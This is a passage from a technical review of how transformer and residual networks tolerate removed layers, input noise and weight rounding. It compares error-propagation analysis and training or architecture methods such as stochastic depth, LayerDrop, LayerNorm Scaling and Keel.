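A missing layer therefore does little harm if its update was small or if later layers shrink the error. The harm also depends on the error's final direction. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) estimates the change in loss from the dot product of the final error and the loss gradient, so an error at right angles to that gradient leaves the loss unchanged to first order.

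*Chaos in reason* (2026) expands the effect of one layer on the error's length:

$$\|(I+J)e\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \|Je\|^2 + 2\,e\cdot Je.$$

A layer that doesn't respond to the error has $Je = 0$ and passes the error on unchanged. A layer shrinks the error only if its response opposes the error strongly enough for the last term to outweigh the second. Chen and colleagues measured this kind of cancellation in Qwen3-32B after rounding its weights.

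Garcia estimated the spectral norm of each layer's Jacobian, which is the most the Jacobian can stretch a small error. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm fell from 1.8 in the second layer to about 0.75 near the end, then rose in the last layer. In Pythia-410M, it rose from about 1 in the middle to 12 in the last layer. Garcia expects errors to decay where the norm is below 1, but this Jacobian $J$ appears to cover only the layer's update and omit the identity term from the residual connection. With a norm of 0.75, the full Jacobian $I + J$ could stretch an error to 1.75 times its length or shrink it to a quarter, depending on the error's direction.

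The average stretch can also be much smaller than the largest. Suppose the whole product stretches one of 768 directions fiftyfold and leaves the others unchanged. Random noise then grows about twofold, while a perturbation that an attacker aligns with the stretched direction grows fiftyfold. This is one way a classifier can withstand random noise but fail under adversarial perturbations.

*Later Is Better* (2026) measured the average stretch in a trained Vision Transformer, using noise of equal strength in every direction. Noise added at earlier layers generally grew more by the time it reached the classifier. That makes sense if most layers amplify errors slightly, since early noise passes through more of them. However, *AG-REPA* (2026), a study of audio-generating models, notes that the product can also shrink an error, so the formula doesn't prove that early layers are always more sensitive.

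### Two layers by hand

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 2. Layer 1 adds a fixed amount, and layer 2 adds or subtracts a tenth of the square of its input.

Layer 1 adds 0.5, so layer 2 receives 2.5, adds 0.625 and outputs 3.125. Without layer 1, layer 2 receives 2, adds 0.4 and outputs 2.4, so the true error is −0.725. The derivative of layer 2's update at 2.5 is 0.5, so the formula estimates the error as $1.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.75$.

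| Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Intact output | Output without layer 1 | True error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $+0.1h^2$ | 3.125 | 2.4 | −0.725 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | $-0.1h^2$ | 1.875 | 1.6 | −0.275 | −0.25 |
| 2 | $+0.1h^2$ | 5.6 | 2.4 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| 2 | $-0.1h^2$ | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

A missing update of 0.5 does more than twice as much damage when layer 2 amplifies the error as when layer 2 corrects it. Making the missing update four times as large makes the estimate sixteen times as inaccurate (off by 0.4 instead of 0.025), because the formula leaves out terms that depend on the square of the error. In the last row, the estimate is only half the true error.

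### When the approximation fails

The approximation is least reliable for the first layers, whose updates can be as large as the residual stream. It also fails when an error pushes the state out of a stable region or changes which token a softmax gives the most weight.

In *Output-Aware Block Influence*, Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a first-order estimate can identify removable layers. They used published average Jacobians, one per layer, that map a change at that layer to its expected effect on the final stream. They applied each Jacobian to its layer's update, then removed the layers with the smallest estimated effects.

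Removing the eight layers chosen using the first-order score lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 58.1% to 29.1% and raised its perplexity from 13 to about 52,000. Removing the set chosen using Block Influence, which does not account for later layers, left accuracy at 38.2% and perplexity at 202. The first-order score had favoured early layers for removal, and removing even one of these can multiply perplexity more than a hundredfold.

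A likely reason is that early updates are small in absolute terms but large compared with the residual stream they are added to, so the small-error assumption fails. Averaging the Jacobians could also hide large effects that point in opposite directions on different texts. The experiment shows that this score fails but doesn't test the formula with each input's own Jacobian.

Lemoi and colleagues did better when they used the same maps to measure how far each layer turns the stream, as judged at the output. With eight layers removed, Gemma-3-12B scored 50.6% using this measure and 31.3% using Block Influence. Block Influence selected middle layers that barely turn the stream locally, but removing just one of them can raise perplexity up to twentyfold. So information about later layers is useful, even though the first-order size of the error was a poor guide.

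The formula also shows why the damage from several missing layers doesn't simply add up. Suppose layers $s$ and $t$ are both missing, $s$ comes first, and $e_t$ is the error that reaches layer $t$. If layer $t$ were present, it would turn this error into $(I+J_t)e_t$. Without it, the error stays at $e_t$ and the model also loses $f_t(h_t)$. Just after layer $t$, the combined error therefore differs from the sum of the two separate errors by

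$$-J_t e_t.$$

If layer $t$ would have corrected the error caused by another layer's removal, removing both layers leaves a larger error than would be expected from removing each one separately. This would fit the extra damage that Garcia measured with three layers missing from GPT-2 Medium.

By contrast, swapping two neighbouring layers changes the residual stream by only about $J_i f_{i+1} - J_{i+1} f_i$, which can be small even when both layers make large updates.

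### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explained tolerance to missing layers by counting the paths through a residual network. A signal can go through each layer's computation or around it, so $n$ layers give $2^n$ paths. Deleting one layer removes every path that goes through its computation and leaves half the total, $2^{n-1}$. A network without residual connections has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

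Most paths are of medium length. In a network with 54 removable blocks, more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Deleting $d$ of the $n$ blocks leaves this share of the paths that pass through $x$ blocks:

$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}.$$

Deleting ten blocks leaves intact about 34% of the paths that pass through five blocks and 10% of those that pass through ten, but only 0.04% of those that pass through 27. Veit and colleagues also found that nearly all the training gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They argue that the network keeps working because many of these short paths remain intact.

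Counting paths doesn't prove that a network works as an ensemble, a group of models that vote. For two layers, the output is

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)).$$

The second layer receives the sum $x + f_1(x)$ and can combine the two terms in ways it couldn't if they arrived separately. The expression splits into four separate paths only if $f_2$ is linear. The paths also share layers, so their errors are not independent.

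Deleting any single layer leaves half the paths, but deleting the first layer of a language model ruins its predictions. The fraction left also depends on what we count as a step. If we count the attention and MLP sublayers separately, removing one Transformer layer leaves a quarter of the paths instead of half.

Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles. Their main evidence that these networks behave like ensembles is that the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, as it would if an ensemble lost members. But the error would also rise smoothly if each block made a small, unique contribution.

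### Why late layers turn the stream less

Pre-layer normalization does not rescale the residual stream itself, so the stream grows as sublayers add to it. In the idealized case described earlier, it grows with the square root of the number of sublayers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a layer could overwrite such a stream only with an update about as long as the stream itself. Training makes the outputs of later sublayers longer, probably through the learned scaling factors in the normalization step, and this partly compensates for the stream's growth.

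A longer stream also makes a layer less sensitive to errors. Normalization divides the stream by its spread $\sigma$, so the Jacobian contains a factor of $1/\sigma$. If the stream becomes ten times as long, an update of fixed size turns it only about a tenth as far, and the layer responds a tenth as strongly to an error of fixed size. Late layers should then do little to correct or amplify earlier errors.

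Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame this growth for weak late layers. They bound how much the final stream can change per unit of change in the first layer's input by

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. If the variance $\sigma_l^2$ grows exponentially with depth, the factors quickly approach 1, so late layers respond less and less to changes in their input.

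Sun and colleagues say in their abstract that variance grows exponentially, but their proof only places the growth somewhere between linear and exponential. If the growth is linear, they say the bound grows in proportion to depth, but the product above grows roughly as $e^{2A\sqrt{L}}$, which is faster. The model may also need a layer whose Jacobian is near zero, because that layer may add a constant vector that later layers need.

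Their experiments are more convincing. They trained two language models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they applied normalization. With pre-layer normalization, removing most layers after the first barely affected accuracy on a set of school science questions. When normalization came after each addition, as in the original Transformer, the late layers became critical and the early ones easier to remove. This is direct evidence that where normalization is placed affects which layers a model can lose, though it comes from only one pair of small models.

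*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of different depths at a controlled width. In deeper models, the variance after the last layer was higher and individual layers contributed less. But Garcia found that late layers in Pythia-410M can strongly amplify some errors, so late layers don't always become insensitive.

### Three accounts of what extra layers do

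*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of how models use depth. In compositional assembly, each layer builds a higher level of abstraction from the results of earlier ones. In procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along a smooth path, so a deeper model follows that path more accurately. In ensemble averaging, many layers compute similar approximations of the same transformation, and their separate errors partly cancel.

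To test these accounts, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, while the middle layers turned it by much smaller angles of similar size. Only 0.4% of tokens, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. They take this as evidence against compositional assembly in the middle layers, because under that account simple tokens should need fewer layers than difficult ones.

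Across the Pythia models, the average angle by which a middle layer turned the stream was roughly inversely proportional to depth, so in a model with four times as many layers it was about a quarter as large. Stream growth alone would cause a slower decline. If the updates were of equal size and at right angles to one another, the average angle would fall only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so four times the depth would halve it.

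Consecutive updates also pointed in quite different directions, which is evidence against the idea that they are steps along a smooth path. Qwen-2.5 and OPT, another family of language models, broadly showed the same patterns, although OPT's last layer did not rotate the residual stream as far.

### Fitting the effect of depth on loss

Liu and colleagues then split a model's loss into parts for width $m$, depth $\ell$ and the amount of training data $D$:

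$$\text{loss} = E + u\,m^{-\alpha} + v\,\ell^{-\beta} + w\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are constants. Liu and colleagues fitted this equation to 203 data points from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and training data, after leaving out the 40 points with the highest losses. The fitted depth exponent $\beta$ was $1.2 \pm 0.3$, or $1.1 \pm 0.2$ when they counted only the layers between the first and last. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the depth halves the depth-related part of the loss.

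The fit predicted held-out points to within about 0.4%, but that doesn't show that it separated the effects of depth and width correctly. The Chinchilla models generally become wider as they become deeper, so some of the benefit the fit attributes to depth could come from width. It is also puzzling that one of the paper's robustness checks, refitting on resampled data, gave exponents averaging 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, when the standard error in the main fit was 0.3.

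The law can't continue indefinitely in ordinary models either. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with pre-layer normalization stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512, though it included only one training run per method at 512 layers.

### A small model without attention

Procedural assembly and ensemble averaging can both produce an exponent near 1, so Liu and colleagues built a small model to tell them apart. A fixed "teacher" network with 128 layers generated the target outputs, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to match them. Each layer was an MLP with a residual connection and no attention, and the residual stream had only 32 coordinates.

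In one version, every teacher layer had the same weights, so the teacher's stream followed a smooth path. The student's loss then fell as a power of $1/\ell$, with an exponent from 1 to 3 depending on how sharply the teacher's probabilities favoured particular outputs. In the other version, each layer had independent random weights, so the path was jagged, and the loss fell roughly as $1/\ell$.

Both results follow from adding up small errors. In ensemble averaging, each of $\ell$ layers contributes an error proportional to $1/\ell$. Independent errors add up like a random walk, so the total is proportional to

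$$\sqrt{\ell}\times\frac{1}{\ell} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}.$$

Near the best prediction, loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls as $1/\ell$. On a smooth path, a well-trained student's error at each step is proportional to $1/\ell^2$. The total error is then proportional to $\ell^{-3/2}$, so the loss falls as $1/\ell^3$.

Student models trained on the smooth teacher had an exponent near 1 only while their training was unfinished, and sharply peaked probabilities made training much slower. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensemble averaging is the more likely explanation for language models. But language models also learn from sharply peaked targets, so their training may be incomplete too, and an exponent near 1 doesn't rule out a smooth path. The large angles between consecutive updates are better evidence against a smooth path.

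The small model supports ensemble averaging as a possible mechanism but gives little direct evidence about missing layers. Liu and colleagues did not remove layers from the students, and a model without attention can't show how errors spread between tokens. Liu and colleagues also accept that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. That would be compatible with an essential first layer and with the broad stages of inference that Lad and colleagues proposed.

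### How much similarity exists before training

If residual connections alone make layers look redundant, that redundancy should already be present in a model with random weights. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, tested this with a measure of how similar the stream is at different layers. Their definition is equivalent to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathrm{CKA}(i,j)}.$$

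If all pairs of different layers have a CKA of 0, this effective depth is $L$, and if all have a CKA of 1, it is 1. Now suppose every layer adds an equally large update that is unrelated to the others. Layer 20 then shares half of its accumulated updates with layer 10, and in general the similarity between an earlier layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ is $i/j$. Adding up all the pairs gives

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1},$$

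which is always below 2. A network can therefore have an effective depth below 2 by this measure even if every layer adds something completely new.

The next table compares trained models with copies that have random weights. Each value is a ratio published by Gahtan and colleagues, multiplied by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Random weights | Trained | Unrelated updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
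| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Effective depth is tiny compared with the number of layers in both trained and random models. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that architecture and initialization largely determine the scale of the similarity between layers. They divide effective depth by the number of layers and report a maximum difference of only 0.018 between trained and random models. This division makes the effect of training look smaller than it is, because nearly all the measured effective depths lie between 1 and 2. In Qwen3.5-2B, training lowered effective depth from 1.5 to 1.1, nearly half of that range. In Llama-3.1-8B, training made the layers less alike.

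Fifteen of the 16 trained models fell below the value for unrelated updates, mainly because their updates were correlated. Updates can be correlated even if consecutive ones point in different directions, as Liu and colleagues found. CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange a set of inputs, regardless of any rotation between them.

The architecture can make neighbouring streams similar before training, but that doesn't mean an untrained model tolerates damage. In Chen and colleagues' rounding experiment, training was what limited the error. Gahtan and colleagues likewise caution that a low effective depth doesn't show that a model leaves layers unused.

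### What each account predicts as depth grows

The accounts make different predictions about missing layers. The derivations below assume that later layers change the size of an error by a factor that doesn't depend on depth, and that KL divergence grows with the square of the error. They apply to typical middle layers, not to the first or last.

In ensemble averaging, each of $L$ layers contributes $1/L$ of the final result plus its own small error. Removing one layer causes an error proportional to $1/L$, so the resulting KL divergence falls as $1/L^2$.

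Removing a share $p$ of the layers has two possible outcomes. If normalization rescales the remaining contributions into a proper average, only their errors matter, and the damage is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)L}.$$

If the contributions simply add up, the model loses a share $p$ of the result however deep it is, and the damage is about $p^2$.

If the layers move the residual stream along a smooth path, removing one of the $L$ layers skips $1/L$ of the path, and removing a share $p$ of the layers skips a share $p$ of the path. If the updates are instead equal in size but unrelated in direction, the stream's norm is proportional to $\sqrt{L}$. The norm of one missing update is then $1/\sqrt{L}$ of the stream's norm, and the combined norm of a missing share $p$ of the updates is $\sqrt{p}$ of it.

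In compositional assembly, an essential step is as important in a deep model as in a shallow one. If a task needs $k$ particular layers, removing a random share $p$ of all layers leaves those $k$ in place with a probability of about $(1-p)^k$. With a tenth of the layers missing, this probability is 35% for ten essential layers and 12% for twenty.

| Account | Damage from one missing layer | Damage from a missing share $p$ |
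|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, rescaled | falls as $1/L^2$ | falls as $1/L$ |
| Ensemble, not rescaled | falls as $1/L^2$ | does not depend on depth |
| Smooth path | falls as $1/L^2$ | does not depend on depth |
| Unrelated updates | falls as $1/L$ | does not depend on depth |
| Composition | does not fall if the layer is essential | grows if deeper models use more essential steps |

Every account except composition predicts that deeper models will tolerate a single missing layer better, so observing this can't distinguish among the other accounts. Measuring how quickly the damage falls with depth would help more, because doubling the depth should halve the KL divergence if updates are unrelated and quarter it under ensemble averaging or a smooth path.

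*Transformer Layers as Painters* found that the performance of Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers declined similarly when they lost the same share of their layers. If the models behaved like rescaled ensembles, the 80-layer model should suffer only 40% as much damage as the 32-layer one. The result better fits the accounts in which damage doesn't depend on depth, but it is weak evidence because the models also differ in width and the experiment measured benchmark scores, not KL divergence.

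For input noise, the predictions are different again. Suppose that in a deeper model each layer does proportionally less and so changes an error by a factor of $1 + a/L$, where $a$ is fixed. Over all $L$ layers, the combined factor is

$$\left(1+\frac{a}{L}\right)^L \approx e^a.$$

With $a = 1$, noise grows 2.6-fold through 12 layers and 2.7-fold through 80. With $a = -1$, it shrinks to 35% of its original size through 12 layers and 37% through 80. Under these assumptions, extra depth makes a single missing layer much less harmful but hardly changes how well the model withstands noise. Benchmark comparisons can't yet test this prediction, because the models they compare differ in width or training data as well as depth.

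## Experiments that change training or architecture

To test what makes a model tolerate damage, researchers can train two models that differ in one respect and then damage both in the same way. Comparing finished models of different sizes can't isolate the cause, because they usually differ in training data and recipe too.

### Skipping layers at random during training

Ordinary training never includes a run with a layer missing. Stochastic depth adds such runs on purpose. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, introduced it to make very deep residual image networks easier and faster to train. For each batch of images, they draw a random number $b_l$ for every block, equal to 1 with probability $p_l$ and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a final nonlinearity, the rule is

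$$h_{l+1} = h_l + b_l f_l(h_l), \qquad p_l = 1 - \frac{l}{L}(1-p_L).$$

With $p_L = 0.5$, the early blocks run in nearly every batch and the last block runs in half of them. In a network with 54 blocks, about 40 run per batch on average. Later blocks therefore train both with and without each earlier block's update, which should make a missing update less disruptive. At test time all the blocks run, but the network multiplies each block's output by $p_l$ to match its average contribution during training.

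Stochastic depth lowered the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%. On ImageNet it made no real difference (21.78% error without it and 21.98% with it).

In *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025) trained the same 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without stochastic depth, then skipped many different sets of blocks. Average accuracy fell much more slowly in the network trained with stochastic depth as more blocks were skipped. The choice of blocks still mattered, and with 37 of the 54 skipped, accuracy differed by almost 50 percentage points between the best and worst sets.

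Korol and colleagues also used the test images to choose which blocks to skip, which inflates the accuracy of their chosen sets. The comparison of averages doesn't have this problem, and it is good evidence that training with missing blocks makes a network more tolerant of losing them, although only in a small convolutional network.

### LayerDrop in Transformers

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, did much the same with Transformers and called the method LayerDrop. In each training step, every layer has the same chance $p$ of being absent, whatever its depth. To prepare a model with $N$ layers for running with only $r$ of them, the matching drop rate is

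$$p = 1 - \frac{r}{N}.$$

Cutting a model from 16 layers to 8 would call for a layer drop rate of 0.5 during training, but Fan and colleagues mostly used 0.2. At that rate, a 16-layer model is missing at least half its layers in only about 0.7% of training steps.

A 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop still performed well after Fan and colleagues deleted every other layer. Its validation perplexity was 20.78 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuning the shortened model improved this only to 20.56. Models trained without LayerDrop did poorly at language modelling, translation and summarization after similar cuts.

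Even after training with LayerDrop, the first and last layers mattered most when Fan and colleagues removed random sets of eight layers. Removing the first or last half of the layers was especially harmful. Keeping every other layer worked almost as well as searching for the best eight to keep.

The experiment changes only one part of training, but that change both exposes the model to missing layers and reduces overfitting. The intact 16-layer model reached a test perplexity of 18.3, compared with 18.7 for an earlier published model with the same design. That difference is too small to explain how well the model survived losing half its layers. DeiT-Base was also trained with stochastic depth, which may be one reason it tolerated missing layers better than ViT-Base.

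Anyone who wants a smaller model also needs the shortened one to beat a small model trained from scratch, and the results are mixed. After fine-tuning on each task, a LayerDrop version of the language model RoBERTa cut to six layers scored 82.9% on a test of sentence inference, compared with 82.3% for a six-layer RoBERTa trained from scratch. With three layers left, the LayerDrop model was again half a point ahead on that test but four points behind on recognizing paraphrases (75.1% against 79.4%).

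### Practice with damaged inputs

A model can also be trained on noisy inputs. A ViT-Huge trained on the six LAION-C distortions became much better at recognizing images with those distortions, but it may have learned to handle only those six.

An experimenter could test whether training on some distortions helps a model handle others by leaving one distortion out of training and testing the model on it. The control would be a model given equally long extra training on clean images. A similar test for text would have to hold the amount of training text fixed, because adding misspelled copies of clean documents also gives the model more training.

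Gemma performed worse when typing errors ignored the keyboard layout, which suggests that the benefit of training with noise fades as the noise becomes less familiar. This is only a hint, because the experiment didn't compare the same model trained with and without noise.

### LayerNorm Scaling

Stochastic depth makes layers easier to lose. Other designs aim for the opposite, because a layer that a model hardly needs is a waste of computation. Sun and colleagues, whose *The Curse of Depth* blames weak late layers on the growth of the residual stream, proposed LayerNorm Scaling. It multiplies the normalized input of each sublayer in layer $l$ by a fixed factor:

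$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h).$$

Shrinking the inputs of late layers is meant to make those layers matter more. Smaller inputs should lead to smaller updates to the residual stream, which slow its growth. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance of the last layer's output reached about 175 with ordinary pre-layer normalization and about 25 with the scaling. The weight matrix that multiplies the scaled input could cancel the scaling factor, so the method changes how training proceeds more than what the model can compute.

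Sun and colleagues trained matched models with and without the scaling. The scaling lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 at 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 at 1 billion. At 7 billion parameters it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, but those models were trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter.

They then removed one layer at a time from the 130-million-parameter models. With the scaling, the damage was spread more evenly across the layers, and removing late layers reduced accuracy more than in the ordinary model. The normalization rule was the only planned difference between the models, so the test isolates its effect well. However, the models were very small. Even a 250-million-parameter model from the same study, with ordinary normalization, scored only 40% on easy science questions after fine-tuning, where guessing gives about 25%, so a model half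 that size has little accuracy above chance to lose.

A later paper, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), casts doubt on the explanation. According to three diagnostics, models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters made no more use of their late layers with LayerNorm Scaling than without it. If anything, the scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training generally increased the use of depth, with or without the scaling.

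The starting weights may explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues warn that LayerNorm Scaling works less well alongside a common scheme that starts some weights at smaller values in deeper models. In their 250-million-parameter model, adding that scheme to LayerNorm Scaling raised perplexity from 20.35 to 20.79.

LayerNorm Scaling has other limits. In *LayerRoPE*'s experiments, models that used it got worse beyond 96 layers, even when the learning rate was tuned at each depth. When Sun and colleagues applied the scaling factor in its usual place in a small ViT, ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.9% to 66.4%. Moving the factor to the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers raised accuracy to 68.8%.

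### Keel

Chen and Wei went back to normalizing the residual stream after each addition, as the original Transformer does. This makes deep models hard to train, which they trace to the residual path. If the stream and a sublayer's output are equally long and at right angles, their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either, so normalization divides it by $\sqrt{2}$. The training gradient along the residual path shrinks by the same factor at each sublayer, so less than a billionth of it remains after 64 sublayers.

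Their design, Keel, gives the stream much more weight than the new output:

$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\alpha h_l + f_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))\big).$$

$l$ counts sublayers, and $\alpha$ is the total number of them. Each sublayer now multiplies the gradient by $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+1}$, so with 64 sublayers about 99% of it remains.

The next table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks after training on 250 billion tokens.

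| Sublayers | Layers | Pre-layer normalization | Keel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 128 | 64 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| 512 | 256 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 57.9 | 60.9 |

At the greatest depth, the Keel model also trained with a higher learning rate than the other design, because the other design became unstable at that rate. Keel's advantage doesn't depend on the higher rate. In a separate test with 512 sublayers, where both designs used the same learning rates, Keel led by 1.0 point at the low rate, 3.3 at the medium rate and 3.2 at the high rate.

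### Removing layers from Keel

Chen and Wei also trained a Keel model and a model with pre-layer normalization on the same data, then removed one layer at a time and measured the rise in perplexity. (They usually count each sublayer as a layer.) In both models, the first layer was indispensable. Among the remaining layers, removing deeper ones did more damage. The models differed mainly in the early layers, where removals hurt Keel more.

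This is a little surprising, because Keel's updates start out small. If a sublayer's output starts out as long as the stream, each update in a Keel model with 512 sublayers is initially 1/512 as long as the stream it joins. In the idealized pre-layer design, even the last update, which is the smallest relative to the stream, is about 1/23 as long. Small updates at the start of training evidently don't have to leave the trained model with dispensable layers.

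The shared training data makes this a fairly clean test of the architecture, but the results conflict with *The Curse of Depth* on which layers matter least. Chen and Wei found that, after the first few layers, late layers mattered more than early ones, both in their own models and in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. *The Curse of Depth* found that late layers were the easiest to remove in Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models.

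Much of the conflict may come from the choice of metric. Chen and Wei measured perplexity, while Sun and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that can miss much of the damage. Measuring both on the same damaged models would show how much of the disagreement remains when the metrics match.

### Why a better model can be more fragile

The damage from removing a layer is the model's loss without it minus the intact model's loss. This difference can grow because the intact model got better. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 per token intact and 3.1 without a certain layer, while a second has 2.8 and 3.05. Removing the layer raises the second model's loss by two and a half times as much, but the second model has the lower loss both with and without the layer.

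Liu and colleagues argue that similar layers mostly average out one another's errors. They consider this an inefficient use of depth and call for designs that make layers build on earlier results. A model that got more work out of each layer in this way might need fewer layers to reach the same loss, but it would also tolerate losing fewer of them.

However, a model can improve without becoming more fragile. LayerDrop slightly improved the intact model while making it much easier to shorten. Fragility can also simply reflect damage, as in models that became more sensitive to weight noise after very long training. The performance lost by removing layers is therefore hard to interpret without the intact model's score.

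### Changing depth alone

Keel and LayerNorm Scaling change how a model uses its layers. Isolating the effect of depth requires changing only the number of layers, as *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* did with models of 12 to 32 layers. It found that individual layers contribute less in deeper models. But the added layers gave the deepest model about 2.7 times as many layer parameters as the shallowest, so parameter count could explain the finding.

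Chen and Wei held the parameter count at about 3 billion instead. With pre-layer normalization, a model with 256 layers and a width of 1,024 averaged 52.3 on their benchmarks, and one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048 averaged 52.2. The deep model scored higher on GSM8K math problems (38.1 against 35.3), and a deep Keel model scored higher still (43.8). The two shapes used different learning rates, but otherwise the comparison is a good test of how depth affects quality. Removing the same share of layers from the deep and wide models, or feeding both misspelled text, would test how depth affects tolerance.

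### Following Pythia through training

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is another way to hold the architecture and data source fixed. Garcia ran the replacement test (copying one layer over another) and the interchange test (swapping two layers) on checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia 410M and 1.4B, which both have 24 layers. The table shows the average gap between the two tests, calculated as the KL divergence after replacement minus the KL divergence after interchange.

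| Model | Layer pairs | Start | Step 1,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Neighbours | 0.035 | – | 0.263 |
| Pythia 410M | Up to three apart | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.329 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Neighbours | 0.034 | – | 0.403 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Up to three apart | 0.026 | −0.005 | 0.347 |

By the end of training, copying a layer did much more harm on average than swapping two. This fits the idea that layers become specialized but still work in either order. Results varied widely between pairs, however. Among neighbouring layers, the median gap was 0.067 in the 1.4B model and 0.148 in the 410M model, but the largest gap was bigger in the 1.4B model.

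Some of the growth may occur simply because predictions sharpen during training. An untrained model spreads its probability over so many tokens that neither test can change its predictions much, and both can do more harm once the predictions are sharp. This affects the ratio of the two distances less. In small models that Garcia trained for 10,000 steps, interchange did on average 1.37 times as much harm as replacement with 6 layers, 1.01 times with 12, and 0.60 times with 24. The deeper models again had more parameters.

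Neither test shows how tolerance of missing layers develops, because both keep the number of layers the same. Deleting each layer in turn from the same checkpoints would show it directly.

### Diffusion language models

The training objective can change which layers are spare. A diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens in text, and it writes an answer by filling in hidden tokens over many steps. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compared one such model, LLaDA-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model with a nearly identical architecture.

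One experiment compared two ways of setting half of the weights in LLaDA and Llama to zero. The first removed 58% of the weights in the first layer, falling steadily to 42% in the last, and the second did the reverse. LLaDA did 8.4% better when the early layers lost more weights, while Llama did 8.4% worse. Rounding the weights to 3 bits each lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 1.8% and Llama's by 64.7%.

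The early layers of LLaDA therefore tolerate losing weights best. These experiments don't show whether they are also the easiest layers to remove entirely.

One coordinate causes much of the high cosine similarity that makes their streams look redundant. It stays very large at every token through the first half of the network. If two vectors share a coordinate of 10 and their remaining parts are orthogonal and of length 3, their cosine similarity is still $100/109 \approx 0.92$. Setting this one coordinate to zero cut LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated one word over and over. Zeroing Llama's largest coordinate lowered its accuracy by four points.

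LLaDA and Llama had different training data, so Conzelmann and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 160 million parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the objective. The early layers were again more alike in the diffusion model than in the ordinary one (a similarity of 0.88 against 0.82), and the late layers were less alike (0.79 against 0.83). The diffusion model also did best when more weights were removed from its early layers than from its late ones, while the ordinary model generally did best when more were removed from its late layers.

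Comparing this pair isolates the effect of the training objective better than any comparison of finished models. The evidence that diffusion training makes a model more robust overall is weaker, because the small diffusion model started with lower scores, which had less room to fall. It scored higher than the ordinary model only when rounding left 2 bits per weight, where both may have been close to chance.

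Training an existing model further with a diffusion objective may not change which of its layers are spare. DREAM-7B, a diffusion model made by further training the autoregressive model Qwen-2.5-7B, kept almost the same pattern of similarity between layers.
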